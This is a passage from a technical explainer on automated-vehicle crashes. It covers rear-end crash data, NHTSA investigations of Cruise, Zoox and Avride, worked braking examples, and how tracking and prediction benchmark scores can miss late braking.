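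Huang and colleagues compared driverless and partially automated systems using crash reports from July 2021 to May 2022. Another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind in 52 of 130 driverless crashes (40 per cent) and 44 of 84 partially automated crashes (52 per cent). From these shares alone, partially automated cars appear to have the bigger problem with following vehicles.

Those percentages can't support that conclusion. The researchers dropped 308 of the 392 partial-automation reports because they lacked the damage locations or the other vehicle's movement. They counted only crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car, so the study has no figure for crashes in which the automated car hit another vehicle. The two kinds of system also drive on different roads, and one type of crash can make up a large share simply because other types are rare.

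Other analyses suggest that partially automated cars are often the striking vehicle. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) found that these cars crash mostly on highways and are mostly damaged at the front, while driverless cars tend to crash on city streets and be damaged at the rear. *SAE Level 2 ADAS Performance in Specific Crash-Imminent Scenarios* lists hitting the vehicle ahead as one of three common crash scenarios for partially automated cars. This fits the 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's first Tesla investigation, although front damage can also come from hitting a barrier or a tree.

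The reporting rules may explain the difference as much as the technology does. Robotaxi operators had to report a minor bump at a red light, but the same bump in a Tesla never reached the database. Severe highway crashes are those in which a car hits something at speed.

### The same arithmetic from the car behind

A false track or a prediction that overstates the danger can make the ego vehicle a hazard. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a clear road ahead and another vehicle 25 m behind at the same speed. The software reports an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the ego vehicle brakes to a halt. The following driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

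| Ego vehicle's braking | Longest delay the following driver can afford | Result with a delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.1 s | Stops about 12 m behind |
| 6 m/s² | 1.25 s | Hits at 7.7 m/s (17 mph) |
| 8 m/s² | 0.8 s | Hits at 12.6 m/s (28 mph) |

The middle row is the crash from the first worked example, with the ego vehicle now in front. In the last row, the ego vehicle stops in 25 m, so the following vehicle has 25 + 25 = 50 m of road. It covers 30 m before its driver brakes and needs another 33.3 m to stop. Only 20 m remain, so it hits the ego vehicle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 20), or 12.6 m/s.

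An automated car in good condition can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. Many drivers don't brake that hard even in an emergency, and a heavy lorry often can't. The following driver may also react more slowly than usual when the car ahead brakes for a false alarm on an empty road, because there is no queue or red light visible past it to give some warning.

The risk of a crash also depends on how long the false braking lasts. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for one second and then holds 14 m/s, the following vehicle never comes closer than 16 m. From a starting gap of 10 m, common in city traffic, the same braking shrinks the gap to one metre. If the braking lasts two seconds, the following vehicle hits the ego vehicle before its driver has reduced the 9 m/s (20 mph) difference in speed at all. A tracker that drops a false object one second sooner can therefore prevent the crash, even though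 the ego vehicle still brakes unnecessarily.

### Cruise: 7,632 hard stops and a disputed recall

NHTSA has investigated two driverless operators over hard braking. The first investigation, opened on 12 December 2022, initially covered an estimated 242 Cruise cars and three crashes with two injuries, as well as cars that stopped and blocked the road (NHTSA, 2022). According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), each of the three crashes began when the car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. A safety driver was on board in all three.

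An automated car can brake because of a vehicle behind it. If the software predicts that a motorcycle coming up from behind will overtake and cut in, the car may slow down, as it usually does when another vehicle's path is predicted to cross its own. Slowing down works only if the motorcycle does get in front.

Suppose a motorcycle is 10 m behind the ego vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, so the rider has two seconds to steer around it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the motorcycle hits it after 1.2 s, before a rider with a 1.5 s reaction time can brake. The motorcycle is then moving about 12 m/s (27 mph) faster than the ego vehicle, rather than the original 5 m/s.

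The investigation closed on 20 August 2024, when the fleet had grown to 1,194 cars. Using data from Cruise, NHTSA (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events. The count included any braking that met thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not it was justified. NHTSA found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. None of the blocked-road incidents it reviewed had led to a crash.

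Cruise filed a recall on 9 August 2024, at NHTSA's request. The filing gives three causes of unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle following closely, the sensors could lose precision because that vehicle was so near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead, unrelated to the vehicle behind. The remedy was a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning, made throughout 2023 and during a pause in operations.

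Cruise did not accept NHTSA's conclusion. It counted eight related collisions between June 2021 and October 2023, and it told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It did not publish the data behind that claim. NHTSA closed the case partly because the data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates, which compares the cars with Cruise's earlier software, not with human drivers.

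### Zoox: two motorcyclists in five days

The second investigation began on 10 May 2024, after the San Francisco crash and a similar one in Las Vegas four days earlier. In the Las Vegas crash, on 24 April, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Both Zoox vehicles had a safety driver.

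In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and that three people were injured. Zoox had reported three of the collisions under the 2021 order, which did not require it to report the other. Zoox filed a recall on 13 March 2025, and NHTSA closed the case on 31 March. All 258 vehicles under investigation had had the corrected software since November 2024.

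Zoox had argued for months that the two faults were not a defect, since the harm was minor and the situations rare. It reported no further cases after 28 April 2024, and none at any time on its purpose-built robotaxis. A few months without a repeat is modest evidence from such a small fleet, especially since Zoox considered the situations rare.

Motorcyclists are over-represented in these cases because they filter between lanes, follow closely and change speed quickly, which makes their tracks hard to predict and their time margins short. An impact that would dent a car's bumper can throw a rider into traffic. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and later died, according to Understanding AI.

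### Is the driver behind to blame?

Traffic law generally makes the following driver responsible for leaving enough room to stop, and so does the safe-distance formula. Most of the crash record supports this rule. In Wiacek's data, 78 per cent of the driverless cars hit from behind had already stopped, and a driver has little excuse for hitting a car standing at a red light. Another 13 per cent were travelling at a lower steady speed, and 9 per cent were slowing down.

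But a car can help cause a crash for which another driver is legally at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car to be the likely main contributor in 13 per cent of 53 rear-end crashes, although it hit the other vehicle in only 6 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent, about four crashes, they thought the automated car was hit from behind but was probably mostly responsible. Understanding AI found two possible cases of false braking among the 48 crashes it examined. In one, the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, it started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why.

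Judging by these figures and Wiacek's 9 per cent, sudden stops seem to play a part in roughly 4 to 10 per cent of the crashes from behind. The share could be higher, because all three figures depend on the operators' own descriptions, and a car that brakes sharply to a halt and gets hit a second later appears in the data as a stopped car.

There is little public evidence on whether automated cars brake harder or less predictably than people. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Waymo's recorded driving in which human drivers had a shorter time to collision behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. They also cite a study of Californian test reports from 2015 to 2019, in which the most typical crash happened just after the automated car had stopped. Both findings are consistent with automated cars stopping in ways that surprise people, but they describe early software.

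Jang considered whether abrupt braking might distort the comparison of roles by making other vehicles hit the automated car more often. In rear-end crashes, 52 per cent of the driverless cars had stopped by the moment of impact, against 65 per cent of human-driven cars in the same position. Jang saw no sign of distortion because the driverless cars weren't unusually likely to be stationary. The stationary share is a poor test for this, because a car that brakes abruptly for no reason is often still moving when the next vehicle reaches it. Frequent false braking would therefore lower that share, which fits the difference Jang found. Many other things could also produce that difference, including the kinds of road involved.

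The crash rates are a better guide. If driverless cars often braked unexpectedly, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars, but this isn't the case for Waymo. Sudden stops might still cause some crashes involving Waymo's cars, while smooth driving prevents as many others. To answer the question directly, we would need the number of hard-braking events per mile for automated and human-driven cars on the same streets, and a judgement on whether each event was necessary. NHTSA collected data on such events from Cruise and asked five other operators for information, but the published summary gives no rates.

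### What tracking the following vehicle allows

The safe-distance formula has no term for the following vehicle. A planner that uses only this formula brakes equally hard whether the road behind is empty or a lorry is 8 m away. Driverless cars usually have rear-facing sensors, so their planners can take the vehicle behind into account.

The most useful response is to brake earlier and more gently. Suppose three vehicles are traveling at 20 m/s, 25 m apart, with the ego vehicle in the middle, and the lead vehicle brakes to a halt at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 s, it can brake at 4.5 m/s² and still stop 4 m short of the lead vehicle. The driver behind, reacting 1.5 s after the ego vehicle starts to brake, stops 6 m behind it. If a tracking lag delays the ego vehicle's response by another 0.7 s, to 1.2 s, it must brake at 5.8 m/s² just to avoid hitting the lead vehicle, and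 the following vehicle hits it at 6.9 m/s (15 mph).

A larger gap ahead has the same effect as a faster response. A car that detects a close follower can drop back from the lead vehicle so that it doesn't need to brake hard. However, other drivers move into the gap, and an impatient follower may come even closer.

While the car is moving, its other option is to move aside, which requires a free lane, a reliable track of everything in that lane and enough time. A hurried swerve can replace a collision from behind with one from the side. Tracking close followers also introduces errors. Two of the three causes in Cruise's filing came from trying to track and predict road users close behind, and a car that had ignored them would not have braked for either of those reasons.

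Rearward tracking can do very little for a stopped ego vehicle. Suppose a car approaches from behind at 15 m/s. A driver who brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² starts 37.5 m away, while one who brakes hard at 6 m/s² can wait until 18.8 m. Until then, an inattentive driver's approach looks the same as that of a late but competent one. After that point, only 1.25 s remain before impact if the car doesn't slow down. Creeping forward 3 m at 2 m/s² takes 1.7 s, and is possible only if the ego vehicle has left that much room in front of it and nobody is crossing there. In 1.25 s it would move about 1.6 m, which might prevent a gentle bump from a driver who is already braking but makes almost no difference if the driver is looking at a phone.

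Most of the cars hit from behind are stopped, so better rearward tracking can prevent only a minority of these crashes, the ones that the automated car's own braking helped cause.

### Avride: when the automated car does the hitting

Not every company's automated cars run into other vehicles as rarely as Waymo's do. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a company that offers rides in Dallas through Uber. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury, in a fleet of about 200 cars. In each crash the software was driving and a human operator sat in the driver's seat.

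The agency watched video of every Avride crash. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, some hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, and others failed to slow or stop for slow-moving or stopped vehicles ahead. The document doesn't give a number for each type, so the share that were rear-end crashes is unknown. In one respect the operator's presence makes Avride's record worse, because the crashes happened despite a person whose job was to prevent them. It also means the cars were in supervised testing, so the crashes don't show how often the software would crash alone.

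Avride filed a recall covering 223 vehicles on 19 August 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes software that could steer or merge into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there, sometimes so abruptly that the operator had little time to intervene. This fault is different from the braking errors covered here. The stated cause is that the software may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Updates released between January and March 2026, and fully installed by 27 April, restricted lane changes when the software detects a possible conflict. A further update warns the operator of a likely sideways collision.

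The recall does not cover the failures to stop for vehicles ahead. Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents and NHTSA's opening document to 16, but neither gives a cause for any individual crash. The cars may have missed the vehicle ahead, tracked it with the wrong speed, or expected it to move off. They may also have tracked and predicted it correctly but kept too short a gap, which would fit NHTSA's phrase "inappropriate assertiveness". Video of the crashes can't distinguish these explanations. That would take the logged tracks and predictions from the seconds before each impact, which neither Avride nor NHTSA has published.

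## What do the standard tracking and prediction scores measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers routinely test tracking and prediction software on public benchmarks, which are recorded drives where people have labelled the true positions of surrounding vehicles. The software processes a recording, and a formula turns the differences between its output and the labels into a score. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the output cannot change what happens next in the drive.

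Most of these scores average over every labelled object, so a tracker can follow the lead vehicle badly and still score well.

### Counting missed and confused vehicles

Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) counts three kinds of error:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDS) / GT

GT is the number of labelled positions across all frames. FN is the number of these that the tracker missed, FP is the number of positions it reported where there was no object, and IDS is the number of identity switches. Waymo's *3D Tracking* gives the rules for the company's benchmark, which ranks entries by MOTA.

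Trackers attach a confidence to each track, and MOTA depends on how much confidence the software requires before it reports one. Average MOTA (AMOTA) reduces that dependence by averaging over many thresholds. *RESOLVE* (2026) takes the plain average. The nuScenes benchmark, a set of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, uses a scaled version. In *nuScenes* (2019), the score at each threshold is

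max(0, 1 − (IDS + FP + FN − (1 − r)P) / rP)

where P is the number of labelled positions and r is recall, the share of them that the tracker finds. AMOTA is the average over 40 levels of recall from 0.1 to 1. Subtracting (1 − r)P cancels the misses that a given recall implies, so misses lower the score mainly by keeping the tracker from reaching the higher levels. A car on the road runs at one threshold, and the average doesn't show how the tracker performs there.

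Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) gives equal weight to finding vehicles and to keeping their identities straight. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking, writes it as

HOTA = √( ΣA(c) / (TP + FN + FP) ), with A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TP is the number of correct detections, and the sum runs over them. For each correct detection c, TPA counts the frames in which c's vehicle carries c's track number. FNA counts the vehicle's other frames, and FPA counts the track's other frames. The final score averages the result over 19 thresholds for how closely a detection must fit the label.

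Suppose a scene shows 20 vehicles for 20 seconds, with labels twice a second, as in nuScenes. It has 800 labelled positions. Suppose also that the tracker has only one fault, which affects the lead vehicle.

| Fault with the lead vehicle | MOTA falls by | HOTA falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Lost for 1 s, then the same track resumes | 0.25 points | 0.2 points |
| Lost for 1 s halfway through, then a new track starts | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
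| Speed 1.5 m/s too high during 3 s of braking | 0 | 0 |

HOTA falls more when a track breaks, because the new track number makes half of the vehicle's history count as wrongly linked. But each score would fall just as much if the tracker lost a car parked on the far side of the road. Following a vehicle through occlusion also adds little to either score. Waymo's rules ignore labels with no lidar points in the frame, so a car completely hidden behind the lead vehicle doesn't count until it reappears.

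The last row shows the lag from smoothing. With the middle filter from the earlier table, the estimated position of a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² stays within about 0.2 m of its true position. nuScenes accepts any match within 2 m, so it counts every frame as correct, even though the lag can delay braking by a quarter of a second.

KITTI's main tracking leaderboard is even less sensitive to distance because it compares boxes in the camera image, according to cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*. If a tracker places a car at 27 m when it is really 25 m away, the box is about 7 per cent too small in width and height and still overlaps the true box by 86 per cent. That passes 17 of HOTA's 19 overlap thresholds. In the earlier braking example, the same 2 m error adds about 0.27 s to the estimated time to collision.

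A restart of the lead vehicle's track would count as an identity switch. Most papers also report these switches separately, but they have little influence on AMOTA. Among several trackers using the same detector in *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (2025), one made 182 switches and scored 66.6 per cent, while SimpleTrack made 575 and scored 66.8. Changing the detector affects AMOTA far more: the paper's own tracker rose from 71.6 to 77.9 per cent with better detections.

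### Speed errors, late starts and gaps

The nuScenes velocity error measures speed directly. For each of the N objects that the software detected within 2 m of the label, it takes the difference between the estimated velocity v̂ and the true velocity v:

velocity error = (1/N) Σ‖v̂ − v‖

The benchmark defines average velocity error for detections, and some papers, such as *CANMOT* (2026), also report it for tracks. It reflects the lag that MOTA and HOTA miss, but only slightly. In the 20-vehicle scene, an error of 1.5 m/s for one vehicle during three seconds of braking raises the average by about 0.01 m/s. Vehicles that the software misses entirely are left out of the average.

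Velocity error makes up only one tenth of the overall nuScenes detection score, and the formula counts any average error above 1 m/s as 1 m/s. When the benchmark came out, the best camera-only detector had an average error of 1.55 m/s, against 0.32 m/s for a fast lidar detector. The camera detector would have received the same overall score with an error of 5 m/s.

A tracker can score well even where speed is hard to estimate. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset of recordings from driverless racing, tested the simple tracker of Weng and colleagues with the nuScenes scores. The tracker did surprisingly well, although race cars differ in speed far more than cars on ordinary roads. These scores mostly measure how well a tracker matches detections to tracks, which is easy with only a few cars on the track.

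*CANMOT* adds a check on whether a tracker's estimated uncertainty matches its actual errors. The check divides the squared error by the variance the filter estimates. For a single quantity, the result should average about 1. If a filter estimates a typical speed error of 0.5 m/s but lag makes the error 1.5 m/s, the result is 9. If researchers computed this separately for braking vehicles, it would expose the fault Blair described, in which a filter underestimates its error during a manoeuvre.

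Two other nuScenes scores come closest to measuring response delay. Track initialization duration is the time from the start of an object's labelled track until the tracker first detects the object. Longest gap duration is the longest time for which the tracker then loses it. If the tracker never finds an object, both scores equal the length of the whole track. *nuScenes* introduced them because several short breaks may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. These scores and AMOTA can rank trackers differently. In the benchmark's first tests, the camera-based tracker had the shortest gaps, but its AMOTA was 4.5 per cent, against 17.9 per cent for the best lidar-based tracker.

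Initialization duration would capture a delay in starting to track a car revealed by a cut-out, including the wait for several matching detections. But it differs from response delay because it runs from the first label, which may come long before the vehicle is a hazard, to the first detection, when the estimated speed may still be badly wrong. A lead vehicle that suddenly brakes adds nothing to either score if the software has tracked it all along. The labels also come only every half second, too infrequently to show a quarter-second delay.

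Both scores average over all tracks, so a one-second gap in the lead vehicle's track adds 0.05 s to the average in the 20-vehicle scene. Recent papers often leave out both scores. For example, the nuScenes results in *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking* include identity switches and broken tracks, but neither of the duration scores.

### How far a forecast is from what happened

Prediction scores compare a forecast path with the path that the vehicle really took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over all T time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

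ADE = (1/T) Σ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖ŝ_T − s_T‖

Here ŝ is the predicted position and s is the true one. Predictors usually output several paths, so benchmarks mostly use the best-of-k versions, minADE and minFDE, which count only the path with the smallest error. Argoverse 2, a benchmark of about 250,000 recorded scenes, allows six paths, each covering six seconds. *HiMAP* (2026) defines the benchmark's miss rate as the share of cases in which even the best path ends more than 2 m from the true position.

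Counting only the best predicted path is reasonable. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each recording contains one future, although several were possible. A score that penalised the paths a vehicle didn't take would push predictors towards a useless average of the possible paths.

Averages, however, dilute rare errors. Suppose a lead vehicle travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake at 6 m/s² just as the predictor makes its forecast, which assumes constant speed. After 3 s, the forecast puts the vehicle 60 m down the road, but the vehicle has covered only 20 × 3 − ½ × 6 × 3² = 33 m, so the final error is 27 m. If 1 per cent of the test cases are like this, they add only 0.27 m to the mean final error. A predictor that made this mistake but was 0.3 m more accurate in every other case would rank above one that forecast the braking correctly.

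Scoring only the best of six predicted paths can hide the error almost completely. Suppose the lead vehicle keeps a roughly constant speed in five of the paths and brakes at 5.6 m/s² in the sixth, which the predictor gives a probability of 2 per cent. The braking path ends at 34.8 m, giving a minFDE of 1.8 m, so the case doesn't count as a miss. A planner that follows only the most probable path would still place the lead vehicle 27 m too far ahead.

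### Scores that include the probabilities

The Argoverse 2 leaderboard ranks predictors by a score that takes some account of this:

b-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

*SHARP* (2026) describes the added term as a penalty on the probability p given to the best-fitting path. In the braking example, p is 0.02, so the score is 1.8 + 0.96 = 2.76 m. If p had been 0.9, the score would have been 1.81 m. Almost ruling out the braking therefore adds 0.95 m to the score compared with confidently expecting it, and the penalty can never exceed 1 m. If 1 per cent of cases are like this, the difference changes the average score by about 0.01 m, the smallest difference that papers usually report.

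Ranking predictors by b-minFDE can favour one whose most probable path is worse. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares leading predictors on the Argoverse 2 test set. DONUT has the best b-minFDE, 1.79 against 1.84 for DeMo, but its most probable path ends 4.06 m from the truth on average, compared with 3.74 m for DeMo. DeMo would probably be the better choice for a planner that uses only the most probable path, although both distances are averages over all kinds of traffic.

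Waymo's benchmark uses Soft mAP, a form of mean average precision. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* explains the calculation:

1. Sort the vehicles by the shape of the path they really took, such as straight, left turn or stationary. There are eight groups.
2. Within each group, rank all predicted paths by confidence.
3. Count a path as correct if it ends close enough to the truth. The tolerance is separate for errors along and across the direction of travel, and it doubles between walking pace and 11 m/s. If several paths for one vehicle are correct, only the most confident counts, and the others do no harm.
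4. Going down the ranking, compute precision (the share of paths so far that are correct) at each level of recall (the share of vehicles with a correct path so far), and average it.
5. Average the result over the eight groups.

In the braking example, the confident constant-speed paths would rank high and count as wrong, while the correct path would rank near the bottom. Soft mAP therefore penalizes an error that best-of-six distance misses. But a vehicle that brakes from 20 m/s in its lane belongs in the "straight" group, along with all the vehicles that drove on. Each group has equal weight, so a rare U-turn affects the score far more than a rare emergency stop. A ninth group for hard braking would give it the same weight as each of the other groups.

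Soft mAP uses only the order of the confidence values, so it can't show that a predictor is wrong to give sudden stops a 0.5 per cent chance when they happen 5 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues consider the order sufficient for planning. It may be enough for a planner that uses only the top-ranked path, but a planner with a limit on collision risk needs accurate probabilities. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, note that nobody has tested whether their own predictor's scores are suitable for planning.

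Waymo also reports an overlap rate, the share of vehicles whose most probable predicted path runs into another object. This could catch some braking errors, such as a constant-speed forecast that takes the lead vehicle through a stopped queue it is approaching. The overlap rate does not affect the ranking.

### The current leaders

| Benchmark | Ranked by | Leading results in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
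| nuScenes, tracking | AMOTA (higher is better) | 77.9% (2025); 77.6% for an offline tracker (2026) |
| KITTI, tracking cars | HOTA (higher is better) | 83.16% overall; 82.29% for the best entry marked as online (June 2026) |
| Argoverse 2, one vehicle | b-minFDE (lower is better) | 1.79 for DONUT (2025); 1.83 for MoCAR (2026) |
| Waymo, two interacting vehicles | Soft mAP (higher is better) | 0.298 (2025) |

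The two nuScenes figures come from *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking* and *Offline-Poly* (2026). An offline tracker can use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car can't do while driving, so its score is of little use for judging braking. Wu et al. (2026) report 76.5 per cent in *Fusion-Poly* and call it a record for trackers that link separate detections, although the 2025 figure is higher. Tang et al. (2025) reach 66.3 per cent in *S2-Track* with a tracker trained end to end.

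Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* describes a task in which a model predicts the joint paths of two vehicles over eight seconds. Zhou and colleagues won the 2025 contest, and the runner-up in their table scored 0.272. The winning entry still missed in 38 per cent of cases with six attempts. *IMR* (2026) reports a score 0.06 better than the previous best on Argoverse 2's separate multi-vehicle ranking. Waymo's *Challenges* states that the company is holding no formal contests in 2026, though its leaderboards remain open.

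These scores have improved. The simple tracker of Weng and colleagues, which once led the field, now has a HOTA of 70 per cent on KITTI, 13 points behind the leader. But the rankings don't measure how much of the improvement concerns vehicles that the ego vehicle might hit.

### Splitting the scores

Researchers can learn more by splitting a score into categories, as Xu and colleagues did for turns. The vehicle changed its heading by at least 45 degrees in 3,007 of the roughly 25,000 Argoverse 2 validation cases.

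| Best-of-six final error | Turns of 45° or more | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 1.10 m | 1.25 m |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 1.07 m | 1.17 m |

The average error fell by only 8 cm, but the error in turns fell by 38 cm. Turns made up 12 per cent of the cases and accounted for more than half of the overall gain. Scoring braking separately would work in the same way, because the recordings already contain each vehicle's speed.

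Prediction scores also differ by type of road user. In Argoverse 2 results from *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one predictor's best-of-six average error, including the probability penalty, was about 15 per cent higher for buses than overall. This weakness matters after the Cruise crash, although the figure doesn't separate articulated buses from others or slowing buses from moving ones.

Detecting distant cars matters most at high speed. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) evaluates nuScenes objects only within 50 m of the car, a range common in work on that benchmark. The Ford in Philadelphia needed 58 m to stop, even with the hardest possible braking, so it had to start braking before a stopped car came within that range. A tracker could therefore miss every stopped car at the distance where braking had to begin without lowering its score.

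Other evaluations cover longer distances. *Bridging Perspectives* also reports Argoverse 2 results at 150 m, and Waymo's tracking benchmark splits its scores at 35 m and 50 m. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) scores large vehicles out to 150 m on TruckScenes, whose recordings include motorways, fog, snow and darkness. A detector that scores 58 per cent mean average precision on nuScenes scores only 33 per cent on TruckScenes. The paper attributes the drop to harder conditions, and the longer range probably contributes. Even 150 m is less than the 186 m needed for a gentle stop from 75 mph.

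None of these splits separates fast traffic from slow, and none depends on whether an object is in the ego vehicle's path. The simplest way to include relevance is to give the lead vehicle more weight. In the 20-vehicle scene, if each of the lead vehicle's positions counted 20 times, losing it for one second would lower MOTA by 2.6 points instead of 0.25. But someone has to choose the weight and decide which vehicles are relevant, which is difficult in a cut-out because the vehicle that matters most is hidden until the last moment. Scores computed by running a planner on the tracking or prediction output don't need hand-chosen weights.

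### The case for plain averages

A single average lets researchers compare methods over many years, and changing it is disruptive. When KITTI switched its ranking to HOTA in 2021, the organisers recalculated every result and asked researchers to use the new numbers. *nuScenes* defends a single detection score on similar grounds, calling an earlier scheme with 30 separate thresholds "complex, arbitrary and unintuitive". *HOTA* (2020) tries to combine the advantages of single and separate scores, with one number for ranking that divides into scores for detection, association and position.

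Plain averages are also much less noisy than scores for rare events such as hard braking. The Argoverse 2 test set has 24,984 cases, so if a predictor misses 13 per cent of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. If 1 per cent of the cases involve hard braking, there are only about 250 of them, and a miss rate of 30 per cent has a margin of nearly 6 points. Comparing two predictors on the same cases narrows the margin, but small improvements on the braking cases could still be indistinguishable from chance. Weighting also adds noise, and if the lead vehicle counts 20 times, the score is about as noisy as a plain average over a fifth of the data.

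If a benchmark has enough categories, researchers can nearly always find one in which their own method wins. Benchmark organisers can prevent this by fixing the categories in advance, as Waymo does for path shape and distance. A fixed category for hard-braking lead vehicles would need more recordings of them, because they are rare in ordinary driving. The overall average could stay unchanged, since it and the category score come from the same test run.

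## Which tests show that an error would make the car brake late?

Missing the vehicle ahead delays braking, but missing a car parked on the other side of the road usually doesn't affect it. A test can distinguish these errors by running a planner on the software's output and checking whether the error changes how the car would drive. Researchers do this with recorded drives, in simulators where the car's actions affect what happens next, and on test tracks.

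### Errors that change the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to forecast where a car will drive, given a map and the boxes of the vehicles around it. They run the network twice on each scene, first with the labelled boxes and then with a detector's boxes. Their score, the planning KL divergence (PKL), adds up the difference between the two forecasts over roughly the next four seconds:

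PKL = Σ D(p‖q), with D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The first sum runs over the time steps and the second over the cells of a grid around the car. p(x) is the probability that the car will be in cell x given the labelled boxes, and q(x) is the same probability given the detector's boxes, so a perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified example with two outcomes, the lead vehicle is stopping, and the network, given the labelled boxes, assigns 90 per cent to slowing down and 10 per cent to driving on. If the detector misses the lead vehicle and the two probabilities swap, D = 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. If it instead misses a parked car and the probability of slowing down falls to 89 per cent, D is about 0.0005. A count of missed vehicles would be the same for both errors.

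When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from nuScenes scenes, PKL rose more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the benchmark's own detection score hardly changed. They also picked 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79 per cent matched PKL's ranking. The errors were artificial, and some workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

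PKL has two weaknesses as a test for late braking. First, it measures how much the plan changes, but not whether the car brakes more or less. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, and the probability of slowing down rises from 10 to 90 per cent, D is again 1.76, so braking needlessly scores the same as failing to brake. Second, the grid ends 60 m ahead of the car. The Ford in Philadelphia needed 58 m to stop even with the hardest possible braking. A gentler stop would have to begin when the stopped car was still beyond the grid, where failing to detect it would not affect the score.

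The test result also depends on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, argue that a bad score could come from the detector or the planner, and that a better planner might tolerate the same errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) accepts this but advises researchers to verify the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner.

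Ivanovic and Pavone use a cost function instead of a planner. It adds up penalties for drifting from the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users. They set the size of each penalty so that low-cost paths resemble what human drivers did in recordings. For each surrounding vehicle a, they then calculate g, the amount by which the cost changes when that vehicle's predicted position changes, and use it to weight an ordinary error:

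weighted error = (1/N) Σ f(a) × error(a), for example with f(a) = 1 + g(a) / Σg

In one simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had the same displacement error, but one veered into the ego vehicle's path and the other veered away. The first had a g of 0.90 and the second had a g of 0.21, so the dangerous forecast counted for more.

With this example of f, the effect is small in busy scenes. Weights range from 1 for a vehicle with no influence on the plan to 2 for a vehicle with all the influence, so in the 20-vehicle scene used earlier, the lead vehicle's share of the total could rise from 5 per cent to at most 9.5 per cent. The calculation on real driving data also covers only the next three seconds. A car at 75 mph travels about 100 m in that time, little more than half the distance it needs to stop gently.

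### Charging a system for its computing time

A detector that takes 200 ms to process an image reports where vehicles were 200 ms ago. Ordinary benchmarks miss this delay because they compare each output with the labels for the image it came from. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead takes the latest output available to the car at each time t and scores it against the true positions at t. The test works with any standard score.

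On city video at 30 frames a second, the detection score fell from 38.0 to 6.2 when the test took computing time into account. Better scheduling, tracking and short forecasts raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited computing hardware raised it only to 20.3.

Scheduling matters because a detector that starts its next run immediately can produce a more outdated result than one that waits briefly for a new image. If a camera delivers an image every 100 ms and the detector needs 190 ms per image, the newest image is already 90 ms old when the detector finishes its first. If the detector starts on that image at once, it finishes 380 ms after the first image was taken, with a result that is 280 ms out of date. If it waits 10 ms for the next image, it finishes at 390 ms with a result only 190 ms out of date.

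This test exposes long delays well, but a forecast can improve the score without making the car brake sooner. Suppose the lead vehicle starts to brake at 6 m/s² and the software covers a 200 ms delay by assuming constant speed. The predicted position is only 0.12 m wrong, so the box still fits almost perfectly, but the estimated speed is 1.2 m/s too high and the planner receives evidence of the braking 0.2 s late. Scoring speed as well as position would reveal more of this. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) moves in that direction by applying the streaming test to three-dimensional detection from cameras on nuScenes. Li and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires the software to predict the state of the road at the moment the planner will finish its own calculation.

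### Does a smaller prediction error mean better driving?

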